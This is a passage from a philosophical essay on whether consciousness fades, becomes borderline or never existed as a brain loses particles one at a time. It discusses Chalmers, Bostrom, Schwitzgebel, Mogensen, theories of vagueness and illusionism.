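In John Searle's version, the patient realizes that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that the brain can't form this new thought, because its processing hasn't changed. The same answer applies to Mallah's partial brain. Its working parts do what they always did, so it can't form the thought that something is missing.

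Chalmers doesn't object to experience fading when function changes with it. People lose experience gradually as they fall asleep, but a drowsy person doesn't believe he is wide awake and having intense experiences. Removing particles without supplying the missing signals similarly changes function. By the time the visual system is gone, the person can't tell red from pink and no longer praises the uniforms.

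Mallah's version is closer to Joe's case, because the partial brain does have false beliefs about what it sees. But Chalmers limits his claim to rational systems with unimpaired mechanisms. He excludes people with blindness denial, who believe they see but probably have no visual experience. A brain without a visual system is impaired too, even if the signals it receives prevent the rest of it from detecting the loss. Mallah therefore shows that a brain can be badly wrong about its experience after losing parts, but not that a rational, unimpaired system like Joe could be.

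Mallah thinks a dualist who denies experience to silicon could close this gap by treating Joe as a partial brain attached to chips that contribute no experience. Joe would have a smaller experience rather than a paler one. But because Joe has lost no functions, the dualist still has to accept that a fully working system can be wrong about itself. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, appeals instead to vagueness at the boundaries of experience.

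### Less of the same experience

Bostrom's proposal offers another way for Joe's experience to fade. It starts from the premise that copying a brain also copies its experience. If it didn't, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so we would have no moral reason not to do it. In an infinite universe, where every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, we could then never cause any new pain. Bostrom finds these results unacceptable.

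He then assumes that a computer running a suitable program would have experience, and asks what happens as one such computer gradually becomes two. He imagines splitting every wire and component lengthwise and inserting insulation between the halves. At the end, two computers run the same program, and there are two streams of experience.

One way to do this is to insulate longer and longer stretches of circuit. Doubling a single logic gate adds nothing, because one gate is too simple to have an experience. Doubling a long enough stretch produces a fragment of a second stream of experience, and that fragment is a complete duplicate. Bostrom's test is whether the added stretch would have had an experience if it had existed alone. Reversing these steps gives a removal series. It assumes that there is an answer to how small a conscious system can be, but doesn't provide one.

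The other way is to put thin, leaky insulation everywhere and gradually improve it. No fragment separates before the others, so the whole experience seems to be duplicated to some degree. Bostrom asks whether there could be, for example, 1.78 experiences, and uses a single unreliable computer to make the problem clearer.

Suppose that each logic gate gives the right output 99 percent of the time. The chance of 1,000 correct operations in a row is

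$$0.99^{1000} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about one in 23,000. Now consider only a lucky run, in which the computer goes through exactly the states that a perfect machine would. Make the gates less and less reliable, and keep picking lucky runs, until the outputs are completely random. At the start, the computer is running the program. By the end, it is only imitating the program by chance. All its parts are equally unreliable, so the experience doesn't lose one fragment at a time, and Bostrom finds a sharp cut-off implausible. He suggests that the quantity of experience falls smoothly while its quality stays the same. At some stage the machine might have 0.85 of a mind. (Subjects of experience might then come in fractions too.)

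If Joe's experience faded like this, he would be right that the uniforms look bright red, but there would be less of that experience. Bostrom says that reducing a pain from 1 unit to 0.3 means less pain in the same sense as when one person suffers it instead of two.

In the removal series, losing atoms might make the channels in a neuron's membrane less reliable before they stop working, so the quantity of experience might fall in this way for a while. But Bostrom's smooth decline reaches zero only when the outputs are completely random. A machine slightly better than random would still have a small fraction of a rich experience on a lucky enough run. In a footnote, he accepts that every system may have either some experience or none, and says his claim is about how much there is. He also considers treating it as indeterminate whether the program is running at all, with fractions as a more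 precise way of speaking, but that would be a case of indeterminacy rather than shrinking.

### Choosing where the scale starts

Ganesh (2021), in *From Quantifying Vagueness to Pan-nifty-ism*, shows that when a measure of consciousness seems to settle where experience ends, the answer can come from how people set up the measure. The title borrows Dennett's joke about panpsychism, that one could equally well call electrons, protons and everything else "nifty".

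In Ganesh's model, an observer lists some systems that clearly have a property and some that clearly lack it, then finds a score $\phi$ that separates them. Let $\eta$ be the lowest score among the clear cases and $\gamma$ the highest among the clear non-cases. A new system has the property if $\phi \geq \eta$, lacks it if $\phi \leq \gamma$, and is borderline if its score falls between them. An observer who lists no clear non-cases must set $\gamma$ to the lowest possible score.

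Suppose the score is $n/N$, the fraction of a brain's particles that remain, and two observers agree that at least 90 percent of a brain clearly has experience. One also says that 1 percent or less clearly has none, so the borderline cases lie between 1 and 90 percent. The other names no clear non-cases, so only a score of zero counts as having no experience, and even a single particle scores $7 \times 10^{-27}$. If this observer also expects small systems to have small amounts of experience, the particle's low score seems to confirm that it has a little.

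Integrated information theory scores how far a system's parts form an integrated whole, and it treats any score above zero as some degree of consciousness. Ganesh thinks this leads the theory toward panpsychism. Ganesh also says the theory starts from human experience and doesn't identify anything in advance as unconscious.

The model blurs the distinction between a borderline case and a small but definite amount of experience. A panpsychist can also reply that listing a proton as a clear non-case assumes that panpsychism is false. Ganesh takes no position on the metaphysics. But if nobody has ruled out experience in any system, a proton's positive score is not independent evidence that the proton has experience.

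### What is a tiny share of an experience?

A physicalist who identifies experience with some physical quantity can easily define a $10^{-26}$ share of it, but it is much harder to say what having that share would be like.

Suppose a person's experience at one moment contains a billion distinguishable details. A $10^{-26}$ share would be a hundred-millionth of a billionth of one detail, which doesn't seem to mean anything. If richness were proportional to the number of atoms, the experience would be down to its last detail with about $10^{17}$ atoms left. Vividness could perhaps keep falling, but the physical intensity of sound rises by a factor of only about $10^{13}$ from the faintest audible sound to a painful one, and $10^{26}$ is the square of that. Bostrom's kind of quantity doesn't help with the last few atoms either, because they can't go through the states of the original program,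 even by luck.

Experience may not divide this finely. Lee's forthcoming *Consciousness & Continuity*, listed on PhilPeople's *Andrew Y. Lee* page, asks whether experiences such as seeing a blue sky have a continuous or a discrete structure. If they are made of smallest steps, a $10^{-26}$ share may not exist. The last drop would then be a whole step, and the threshold would be larger than the table suggests.

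It is also unclear who would have this tiny experience. A faint sound is faint for the person who hears it and can compare it with louder ones, but four atoms can't remember or compare anything. One answer, in IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, is that there is something it is like for a subject with any degree of awareness of its own mental state. That makes some sense of a very dim experience in a simple brain but gives no reason to expect one in four atoms, so a physicalist can set the amount of experience to zero further up the series. The system one particle larger must then have an experience too slight for anything in the system to detect, and the physicalist has to explain what makes it an experience at all.

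## Borderline experience: neither clearly present nor clearly absent

Defenders of borderline experience hold that, for some systems in the middle of the removal series, there is no determinate answer to whether they have any experience. This lets them avoid positing an exact step at which experience disappears.

It would be indeterminate whether such a system had any experience at all, whereas a very faint experience, like the last gray dot in the shrinking visual field, would still be clearly present. Schwitzgebel extends his comparison with money by noting that a person with one cent clearly has some money, but a person whose last dollar is in transit to a creditor is a borderline case.

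He tentatively suggests several possible cases of borderline experience. If experience requires the flexible learning that bees show, land snails and slugs might be borderline cases. Fetuses and people coming out of anesthesia might go through a borderline stage. Borderline experience could even occur in someone who is fully awake. Most people consciously see an image that appears for 200 milliseconds before another image masks it, but not one that appears for 30 milliseconds. At durations in between, they are often unsure whether they saw anything. Perhaps there is always a fact about whether they experienced the image and they fail to notice it, but it may sometimes be indeterminate.

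### Having "enough" of a graded property

Schwitzgebel's main argument starts from baldness, which he calls a categorical property with a graded basis. A man is bald, not bald or somewhere in the gray area, but the amount of hair he has is a matter of degree, and no number of hairs is the best place to draw the line. He argues that most naturalistic theories give experience the same structure. Each implies that a system has experience if it has enough of some property, though theorists disagree about which one.

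According to global workspace theories, for example, information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. But jellyfish and snails also use nerve signals to coordinate whole-body movements, and no workspace theory specifies exactly how big a workspace must be. Other theories require certain kinds of learning, such as linking two events separated by a short gap, but don't specify how long a gap the animal must bridge. Higher-order theories leave a similar question open, and even a theory that required only a brain would have intermediate cases.

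A property can depend on something that comes in degrees and still have an exact boundary, as "weighs at least 70 kilograms" does. Physics sometimes sets such a boundary, such as the maximum mass of a white dwarf. The argument therefore also needs the premise that neither nature nor the meaning of "experience" sets an exact threshold for experience. Schwitzgebel holds that, by default, we should expect borderline cases wherever tiny steps connect a system that has experience to one that doesn't, unless we find sudden, simultaneous changes in exactly the right places. This seems reasonable for a physicalist, since no current theory specifies a critical amount of the property on which it bases experience. Many philosophers object that they can't conceive of a borderline case, but the argument doesn't depend on imagining one.

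### Papineau and the word for whale oil

In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, the philosopher David Papineau finds a different source of indeterminacy. He is a materialist who thinks people form their concept of pain by mentally pointing to their own pains. Scientists can then look for a material property that is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever they deny it. But more than one property will fit. If a certain process in carbon-based neurons always accompanies reported pain, then so does the causal structure of that process, whatever it is made of.

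To separate the two properties, Papineau imagines a silicon double of a human being with the same structure. When someone pricks it with a pin, it says it is in pain. But it would say this whether pain is the carbon-based process or the structure, because its structure determines what it says. Papineau concludes that nothing about our concept of pain settles which property it refers to, so there is no hidden fact to discover. He thinks the same is true of our general concept of consciousness.

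Papineau borrows an example from Ned Block about the traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Suppose a petroleum substitute arrives that looks and works just like whale oil. If the word referred to a substance with a certain chemistry or biological origin, it doesn't apply to the substitute. If it referred to anything with the right appearance and use, it does. The earlier use of the word may not have settled which of these it meant. Someone who knew all about the substitute's chemistry, origin and use, but still wondered whether it was really whale oil, would be imagining an extra property. He thinks people who insist on a definite answer about the silicon double's pain make the same mistake.

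A natural objection is that experience, like a light, is either on or off. Papineau replies that the double definitely feels however it feels, and that only our concept is vague. This reply is awkward, because anything that definitely feels some way has experience. He is more convincing when he says he sees no reason why the phrase "like something to be" should have a sharp cutoff within a range that includes cats, slugs, plants and stones.

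Papineau contrasts experience with baldness, where it is clear which continuum matters but not where to divide it. Schwitzgebel thinks experience is more like baldness, in that the word "experience" picks out a single property and only its edges are vague. Both could be right, because each of Papineau's candidate properties could also have vague edges.

Papineau's kind of indeterminacy can answer the removal argument only if it has those vague edges. Suppose "experience" could refer either to brain-wide broadcasting or to some simpler local activity that lasts longer as particles are removed. Whether a system has experience would then be indeterminate from when the broadcasting stops until the local activity does. But if each stopped at an exact particle, the indeterminate stretch would have two exact edges, and the single removal at each edge would make a difference.

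### A false premise with no false step

Supervaluationists say the tolerance premise can fail even if no particular removal ends experience, because our use of a vague word doesn't settle exactly where the word applies. We could make "experience" precise in many ways that respect all the clear cases, and each of these sharpenings would put the line in a different place. On their view, a statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither otherwise.

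For example, suppose that in a series of systems with one to six particles, those with five or six clearly have experience and those with one or two clearly don't. A sharpening can then set the minimum for experience at three, four or five particles.

| Statement | At least 3 | At least 4 | At least 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system with 4 has experience | True | True | False | Neither |
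| If 5 has experience, so does 4 | True | True | False | Neither |
| If 4 has experience, so does 3 | True | False | True | Neither |
| If 3 has experience, so does 2 | False | True | True | Neither |
| No removal ever ends experience | False | False | False | False |
| Some removal ends experience | True | True | True | True |

A conditional counts as true here when its first part is false. On every sharpening, some removal ends the experience, so the tolerance premise is false. But each of the three middle conditionals fails on only one sharpening, so none of them is false. The same holds for the full removal series, where a single conditional might fail on only one sharpening out of $10^{22}$ or more. That may be why the premise looks convincing when we check it one removal at a time.

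The last line of the table is a drawback for supervaluationists, who must accept that some removal ends experience. This sounds like a sharp threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that a real threshold would require a particular removal of which it is true that it ends experience, and there isn't one. They must also accept that a borderline system either has experience or doesn't, although it isn't true that it has experience and it isn't true that it doesn't. Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, grants that these results are counterintuitive but argues that its rivals do worse overall.

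Supervaluationism suits physicalists who think many nearly identical physical properties are equally good candidates for what "experience" means. It is less attractive to people who think experience is a single property and that the world, rather than our use of the word, determines which systems have it.

Another option is to give up part of classical logic. Intuitionists don't generally accept that a statement is true whenever its negation is false, so they can reject the tolerance premise without concluding that some removal ends experience. The *Vagueness* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links this approach to Hilary Putnam and Crispin Wright.

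### Degrees of truth

Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Let $t(n)$ be the degree to which it is true that the system with $n$ particles has experience. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that the series has $10^{26}$ steps and that $t$ falls evenly from 1 for the intact brain to 0 for the single particle. On a standard rule from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of complete truth by as much as its second part is less true than its first. Each step of the removal argument is then a conditional with the value

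$$1 - \big(t(n) - t(n-1)\big) = 1 - 10^{-26}.$$

Nobody could tell such a statement from a completely true one. But every time the argument uses one, the conclusion can lose $10^{-26}$ of its truth. A million steps cost only $10^{-20}$, and half the series costs 0.5. The whole series costs everything:

$$1 - 10^{26} \times 10^{-26} = 0.$$

The general claim that every removal is harmless is as true as its least true instance, so its degree of truth is also $1 - 10^{-26}$. Supervaluationists call this claim false, but under Łukasiewicz's rule it is almost completely true, which fits how it strikes most people.

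The result depends on the rule. If each step multiplied the degrees instead, $10^{26}$ such conditionals would leave the conclusion with a value of

$$(1 - 10^{-26})^{10^{26}} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37,$$

so it would be more than a third true that a single particle has experience. To bring that value down to 0, some of the conditionals would have to be much less true.

A degree of truth measures how well the description "has experience" fits a system. A half-true claim that a system has experience is therefore different from half an experience, a point Mogensen makes about Bostrom's fractional quantities of experience. The degree of truth also doesn't measure confidence, although the arithmetic resembles the earlier calculation about an unknown threshold.

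The theory's usual rule makes "A and B" as true as the less true of its parts. For a system halfway down the series, "it has experience and it does not have experience" is therefore half true, although it is a contradiction. Dorothy Edgington avoids this by letting degrees of truth combine as probabilities do, so that a contradiction always gets 0. Critics also doubt that anything could give a vague statement an exact value. Mark Sainsbury remarks that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", objecting to the replacement of one artificially sharp line with infinitely many.

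### Where do the borderline cases begin?

In the series of six, the system with five particles clearly has experience and the system with four is a borderline case, so the fifth particle makes the difference between clear and borderline experience. Allowing borderline cases therefore replaces one sharp line with two, one at each end of the borderline region. Degrees of truth don't remove the difficulty, because there must still be a last system for which "it has experience" is completely true. Philosophers call this the problem of higher-order vagueness.

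Schwitzgebel's argument in particular faces a serious problem here. If the lack of any reason for an exact line between experience and no experience counts against such a line, a similar lack counts against an exact line between clear and borderline experience. The obvious reply is that "borderline" is vague too, so there are borderline cases of borderline cases. Twilight separates day from night, for example, but when twilight begins is also unclear.

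This reply threatens an infinite regress, but the removal series is finite. The systems that definitely have experience form one group, those that definitely definitely have it form a second, and so on. If there are borderline cases at every level, each group is smaller than the one before. Since there are only about $10^{26}$ systems, some group must eventually be empty, and at that level even the intact brain doesn't qualify. If the groups stop shrinking before that, the last one has a sharp boundary.

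Michael Tye would reject the assumption that these groups have exact members. He states his theory of vagueness in vague language, so it never divides the series into sharp regions. Sainsbury goes further, holding that vague words don't sort things into groups with boundaries at all. He compares falling under a vague word to being attracted to a magnetic pole rather than fitting into a pigeonhole. On this view, a human brain lies close to the pole for "has experience" and a proton lies far from it, and nothing has to mark where the attraction stops.

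Wright and Diana Raffman instead deny that there is higher-order vagueness. Raffman observes that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people also avoid repeating "know" several times because the result is confusing, even though it still has a meaning. Bobzien (2013) argues in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings* that philosophers who call higher-order vagueness incoherent or illusory confuse it with a different kind of borderline borderline case, and that the apparent paradox disappears once we separate the two. Wright's position would be uncomfortable for Schwitzgebel, because Wright concludes that there are no definite borderline cases of anything.

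The same problem arises for heaps and baldness, so it is not an objection specifically to borderline experience. But Sainsbury's picture is easier to accept for heaps, because nobody thinks anything important happens when a pile of sand stops being a heap.

### Replacing neurons without fading experience

In a 2025 *Synthese* paper, Mogensen answers Chalmers's fading qualia argument with borderline experience, a third possibility besides sudden disappearance and fading. When Joe is halfway through having his neurons replaced with silicon chips, it is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other experience, so he never has a dull experience that he mistakes for a bright one.

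To make this plausible, Mogensen considers a biological theory on which the vivid experience is a particular pattern of brain activity. The chips preserve the pattern, so Joe's system never changes to a different one. But it becomes unclear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, since nobody can say exactly how much of a brain must be neural tissue. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is certainly no bronze of anyone else.

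Joe may still insist that he is determinately conscious. Mogensen doesn't find this troubling, because Chalmers's principle was that rational, conscious beings are generally right about their experiences, and Joe isn't determinately conscious. The all-silicon system would make the same claim, and anyone who denies that the system has experience already accepts that it would be wrong.

The order of replacement creates a harder problem. If the surgeons replaced all the visual neurons first, one might expect Joe to lose his visual experience and keep the rest. He would then be badly wrong about what he was experiencing, and Chalmers's argument would work again. Mogensen therefore adds a second assumption, neural holism, the view that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only as part of a larger pattern uniting many parts. On this view, the remaining neurons can't support hearing or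 thought on their own. Joe has the entire experience, including vision, if the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, and no experience if it doesn't.

On this view, people who lose their visual cortex can still have experience, because their remaining neurons form a complete pattern that contains no visual information. Joe's chips, however, still contribute visual information to the pattern. Mogensen derives neural holism partly from the view that a person's whole experience at a moment is more basic than its parts, which Chalmers accepts with some caveats. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory counts against holism, because it allows activity in a small region at the back of the brain to produce visual experience by itself. But the person might be unable to report such experience, so Lamme's theory also casts doubt on Chalmers's principle.

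Epistemicists would have to accept that "brain" has an exact boundary, so replacing one neuron would end Joe's vivid experience. Mogensen tries to make that less shocking too. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience could decay while its content stayed the same.

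Many people use Chalmers's argument to support the view that a suitably organized computer would be conscious, but Mogensen shows that someone who holds a biological theory of consciousness can resist the argument.

His answer doesn't apply directly to the removal series. Replacing neurons preserves the pattern of activity, but removing particles eventually changes it. A shrinking brain might well have duller or less complete experiences before reaching a borderline stage. Neural holism also conflicts with Mallah's account of partial brains. If experience belongs to the parts only through the whole, a remnant that receives the right signals from outside won't automatically keep its share of the original experience.

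### When there is no fact about whether a creature feels anything

People rarely mind if there is no fact about whether a man is bald, but they expect there to be one about whether a fish on a hook is in pain, and they hope scientists will discover it. If experience can be borderline, there may be no fact for scientists to discover about whether some creatures have experiences.

How many creatures this affects depends on the kind of indeterminacy. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2022) calls the baldness kind mild. The gradual evolution of the brain probably produced borderline cases, but he expects few or no living species to be borderline, since a good scientific category should divide most animals cleanly. Papineau's kind is more radical. In human beings, a general functional property, such as having a global workspace, always occurs together with the brain mechanism that produces it. Fish,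 birds, insects and octopuses may have the functional property, but they almost certainly lack the mechanism, because it depends on the neocortex, which only mammals have. If "experience" doesn't determinately refer to one or the other, there may be no fact about whether any of these animals feels anything.

Nicholas Shea suggests in reply that the concept refers to whichever property explains our successful predictions, such as that people are more likely to remember things they consciously saw. But Birch thinks that the functional property and the brain mechanism explain the success of such predictions equally well at different levels, so Shea's suggestion doesn't determine which one the concept refers to.

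Borderline experience has serious moral consequences if, as Birch argues, an animal's interests deserve more weight when it consciously feels what happens to it. He describes an experiment by Robyn Crook in which pygmy octopuses groomed the spot where they had been injected with acid. A local anesthetic stopped the grooming, and the octopuses came to prefer the chamber where they had received the anesthetic. On Papineau's view, it could still be indeterminate whether the acid hurt them, and therefore how much their interests should count. Further experiments might reveal exactly how an octopus's nervous system works without making the answer any more determinate.

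## No experience at all

If experience can be borderline, there may be no answer to whether some animals have it. A more drastic view is that nothing has experience, including octopuses, human beings and protons. Someone who holds this view accepts the tolerance premise and the claim that a single particle has no experience, but rejects the claim that an intact brain has any.

### Adding particles one at a time

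The upward argument starts with the single particle at the bottom of the series and puts the brain back together:

$$\text{not } E(1), \qquad \text{for every } n < N,\ \text{if not } E(n) \text{ then not } E(n+1), \qquad \text{therefore not } E(N).$$

The logic is valid. If one particle has no experience, two have none, and so on through about $10^{26}$ additions to the intact brain.

The first few additions are the easiest to challenge, because the second particle doubles the size of the system. But the argument can start with a larger system, such as a speck of brain tissue with a million atoms. This is about a hundred-millionth of a cell, and few people apart from panpsychists would say it has experience. The next atom enlarges it by only one part in a million, and each later atom adds an even smaller fraction.

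Most people would take the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is false. To accept the conclusion, you would need a reason to trust the tolerance premise more than your own experience. Unger thought he had a similar reason in the case of ordinary objects.

### Unger's swizzle stick

Unger defended his conclusions in *There are no ordinary things* (1979) and *I do not exist* (1979). Grim's *Taking Sorites Arguments Seriously* quotes his argument about one of his examples, the swizzle stick, a small rod for stirring drinks. The argument supposes that there is at least one swizzle stick, that any swizzle stick consists of more than one atom but only a finite number, and that removing one atom in the least harmful way never makes the difference between there being a swizzle stick and there not being one. We could then remove atoms until only one was left and still have a swizzle stick,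 which contradicts the claim that it needs more than one. Unger concludes that there are no swizzle sticks. He argues against his own existence in the same way, with cells in place of atoms.

In *Why There Are No People*, Unger trusts the premise about small removals because he thinks it is part of what words like "stone" and "person" mean. To illustrate, he invents the word "nacknick" for things with a certain odd shape. He teaches it with one example and two rules: anything that differs only minutely in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick, and some things with very different shapes are not. A long enough series of minute differences leads from the example to one of those other things, which under the rules is both a nacknick and not a nacknick. The word is therefore as inconsistent as "perfectly square triangle", and nothing could be a nacknick. Unger believes that people learned "stone"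 and "person" in much the same way, so he concludes that there are no stones or people either.

Unger makes the contradiction exact with another invented word, "tinkergrid". The standard tinkergrid is a cube made of a thousand smaller cubes. It has 3,630 line segments and 1,331 nodes where they meet, or 4,961 parts in all. Unger stipulates that adding or removing one or two parts always leaves a tinkergrid, and that every tinkergrid has at least one part. After 4,961 removals nothing is left, yet the first rule still implies there is a tinkergrid. He expects that people could easily learn and use the word without noticing the problem.

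These examples show that a useful word can have contradictory rules, but they don't show that "person" does. Speakers may treat "one atom makes no difference" as a good rule of thumb without accepting that it never fails. Unger also argues that there are no borderline cases, because a word either applies to an object or does not. But supervaluationists accept that premise and still allow borderline cases, so Unger's argument doesn't refute them.

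Unger's reasoning applies to experience only if "experience" is a word like "bumpy", which he contrasts with "absolutely flat". A surface that differs minutely from a bumpy one is also bumpy, but even a few tiny bumps stop a surface from being absolutely flat. If experience is either on or off, like Simon's light, then "has experience" resembles "not absolutely flat" and has an exact boundary. In that case, Unger's account of vague words gives no reason to believe the tolerance premise.

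Unger doesn't claim that nothing exists. *The Sorites paradox* (2012), a book chapter that credits him with reviving the puzzle, suggests that his calling himself a nihilist may be part of the reason philosophers haven't taken him seriously enough. His reasoning leaves the atoms of the swizzle stick in place, and they stir drinks as well as before. But if there is no experience, it is harder to say what is left where there seemed to be a pain.

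### What illusionists put in place of experience

Keith Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares experience with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Faced with an apparent case, scientists could revise physics, try to explain the power by known forces, or look for the trick. Illusionists take the third approach to experience. They think the brain monitors its own states but represents them in a simplified and misleading way. A toothache is a complicated state with many effects on attention, mood and behavior, but to the sufferer it seems to have one simple, awful quality.

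Frankish calls the physical properties that cause this mistake quasi-phenomenal. When someone looks at a tomato, for example, quasi-phenomenal redness is whatever property of their visual state leads them to judge that there is a reddish feel. The feel doesn't exist. The misleading representation can't have a feel either, because then there would be experience after all. Illusionists must therefore explain the representation entirely by what it does, which Frankish admits is a hard problem. He also expects the illusion to persist in people who know about it, as many optical illusions do.

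Frankish argues for illusionism without appealing to the removal of particles. He notes that even many opponents of physicalism accept that brain processes can explain everything people say about their experience. If brain processes could also explain everything people say about UFOs, we would have a reason to discount the reports. He adds that when something resists physical explanation and can be detected from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.

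Illusionists hold that removing particles never ends experience, because there was no experience to begin with. Instead, the removals change a set of dispositions. Suppose we could ask each system in the series a hundred times whether its toothache feels like anything. The intact brain would say yes every time. A damaged system might say yes 80 times and mumble the rest, and eventually the systems couldn't understand the question. There needn't be an exact step at which the disposition to say yes disappears, just as there needn't be an exact amount of water that stops a damp match from being flammable, and the borderline cases are no more mysterious than borderline cases of baldness.

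The illusion's extent down the series depends on what kind of illusion it is. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish considers whether it is only a mistaken belief or also involves something like perception of the brain's own activity. A belief about experience probably requires concepts, which a shrinking brain might lose early, but simpler self-monitoring might last longer.

In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024), Frankish argues that the gradual development of animals and children favors his view. If experience is an inner show that is either on or off, it must begin at some exact point, and he can't think of a principled way to choose that point. He would instead locate each creature in a "consciousness space" according to what it is sensitive to and how it reacts. This gives his view an advantage over the on-off view, but not over the view that experience can be borderline, which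 doesn't need an exact starting point either.

### Is anything more certain than experience?

The main objection to illusionism is that people know they have experience better than they know any premise of an argument that they don't. In *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, a reply to Frankish, Goff is inclined to think illusionism is both obviously false and self-defeating.

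A little arithmetic shows how much this matters for the upward argument. The three claims that generate the puzzle can't all be true, so the probabilities that a consistent person gives them can't add up to more than 2. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that the intact brain has experience, and 95 percent sure that a single particle has none, can therefore give the tolerance premise a probability of at most

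$$2 - 0.999 - 0.95 = 0.051,$$

or about 5 percent. For such a person, the argument is a good reason to reject the tolerance premise and no reason to doubt experience.

Frankish asks what could justify the 99.9 percent, rather than defending the tolerance premise. John Searle holds that with consciousness the appearance is the reality, so if it seems to me that I am having an experience, I am having one. Frankish thinks this depends on what "seems" means. If seeming means having an experience with a certain feel, Searle's claim is trivially true, but illusionists never said things seem to us in that sense. If seeming means that the brain represents itself as having an experience, the representation could be false.

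Chalmers holds that we have a more direct connection to our experiences, called acquaintance, which doesn't depend on any process that could go wrong. Frankish replies that acquaintance couldn't make our thoughts or reports more reliable. We can remember a pain or describe it to a doctor only if the brain represents it, and the brain can represent it wrongly. A creature with the same brain but no experience would report pain just as confidently.

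This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the confidence of people's reports. It is less convincing to someone with a toothache, who may be surer of the pain than of any theory about how the brain represents itself. But illusionists predict that their view will be very hard to believe, so its implausibility doesn't count much against it. They still have to show in detail how a brain could produce such a convincing illusion. The removal series won't settle this dispute, though the series is much less puzzling for anyone who already accepts illusionism.

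### Quasi-consciousness has to begin somewhere

Schwitzgebel thinks eliminativists still have to choose between a sharp line and a blurred one. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, he argues that his definition by examples doesn't imply that consciousness is non-physical or that people can't be wrong about it. He thinks even philosophers who reject those ideas should therefore agree that consciousness exists.

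For readers who still don't accept that some things have no experience, Schwitzgebel introduces "quasi-consciousness" in *Borderline consciousness*. This is a scientifically acceptable psychological property that the standard examples of conscious states have and the standard examples of nonconscious states lack. If several properties fit, it is the one most useful to science. An awake person has quasi-consciousness and a proton does not, so it must end somewhere as particles are removed, either at an exact step or through borderline cases.

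This objection is logically valid, but neither option is a serious problem for an illusionist. If quasi-consciousness is vague, its borderline cases are like damp matches. If scientists need an exact line, they can draw one, just as the philosopher W. V. Quine suggested stipulating the smallest number of grains that can make a heap. The line would be arbitrary, but systems just above it wouldn't have an experience that systems just below it lacked. A basic law of nature wouldn't have to specify the line either, so Goff's objection to a sharp threshold doesn't apply.

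Quasi-consciousness is a much bigger problem for someone whose reason for denying experience is the upward argument itself. Grim raises a similar difficulty for Unger, who hoped to replace vague words with precise ones. A swizzle stick of exactly $5 \times 10^{23}$ atoms is still a swizzle stick, so if there are no swizzle sticks, there are none with that number of atoms. Grim then defines a "gizzle gick" by an exact range of arrangements of plastic molecules, without using the words "swizzle stick". But anything that met the definition would plainly be a swizzle stick in the ordinary sense, so Unger must deny that there are gizzle gicks too.

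The upward argument also counts against quasi-consciousness. A single particle has no disposition to judge anything, and adding one more never seems enough to create such a disposition, so no brain should have one. An eliminativist who trusts this reasoning has nothing to put in place of experience. Illusionists can avoid this problem because they deny experience on other grounds. They can reject the tolerance premise for quasi-consciousness, as most people do for heaps, but then the upward argument gives them no support.

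### The cost to a physicalist

Most physicalist theories of consciousness try to explain how brain activity could be, or give rise to, experience. Illusionists explain only why people believe they have experience. Frankish thinks other physicalists are closer to illusionism than they realize. Many of them already deny that the feel of an experience is private or impossible to describe, and he doubts that any real feel remains for them to explain.

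In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees that phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion if physicalism is true, but he rejects physicalism. He worries that physicalist illusionism leaves our judgments about consciousness with no rational basis and undermines any explanation of how we arrived at a physical picture of the world. An illusionist could answer that a physicist can learn from a thermometer as long as her brain registers the reading correctly, whether or not seeing it involves phenomenal consciousness.

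The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that if illusionism is true, nobody has ever suffered. Frankish calls this an uncharitable reading. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction, but he accepted that people had seizures. Similarly, illusionists accept that people are in pain and hate it, but reject a theory of what pain is.

Frankish describes a harder challenge from François Kammerer, another illusionist. Every night a man named Piotr wakes up and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it has no lasting effects on him. The hour still seems terrible, apparently because of how it feels. Kammerer then introduces Zombie Piotr, who goes through the same physical and functional states but feels nothing. If Piotr's hour is bad because of how it feels, it would be an amazing coincidence if Zombie Piotr's were exactly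 as bad. Yet if illusionism is true, everyone who has ever been in pain was in Zombie Piotr's position. Kammerer concludes that illusionists will probably have to revise some of their moral views.

Frankish answers that we imagine the two cases differently. We imagine Piotr's pain by remembering our own worst pain and making it worse, but for Zombie Piotr we picture a rough diagram of desires and judgments, which seems less bad. If illusionism is true, the pain we remembered was itself a functional state, so a full picture of Zombie Piotr would include that state too. Frankish also asks us to imagine a pure feel of agony without any of the usual reactions. The person is calm, can think about something pleasant, doesn't want the pain to stop and doesn't believe he is in pain. Frankish doubts he can imagine this, and he certainly doesn't find it worse than having all the reactions without the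 feel.

He suggests, only as a sketch, that pain is bad because it seizes our attention, disrupts our thoughts and creates an overwhelming desire for relief. Many people would say that these reactions matter because they feel awful, and that without any feeling it is unclear why a state that takes over a creature's attention should be bad for the creature. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), which favors eliminativism, recommends keeping a more intuitive understanding of consciousness alongside the theory to avoid mistakes when applying it to moral questions.

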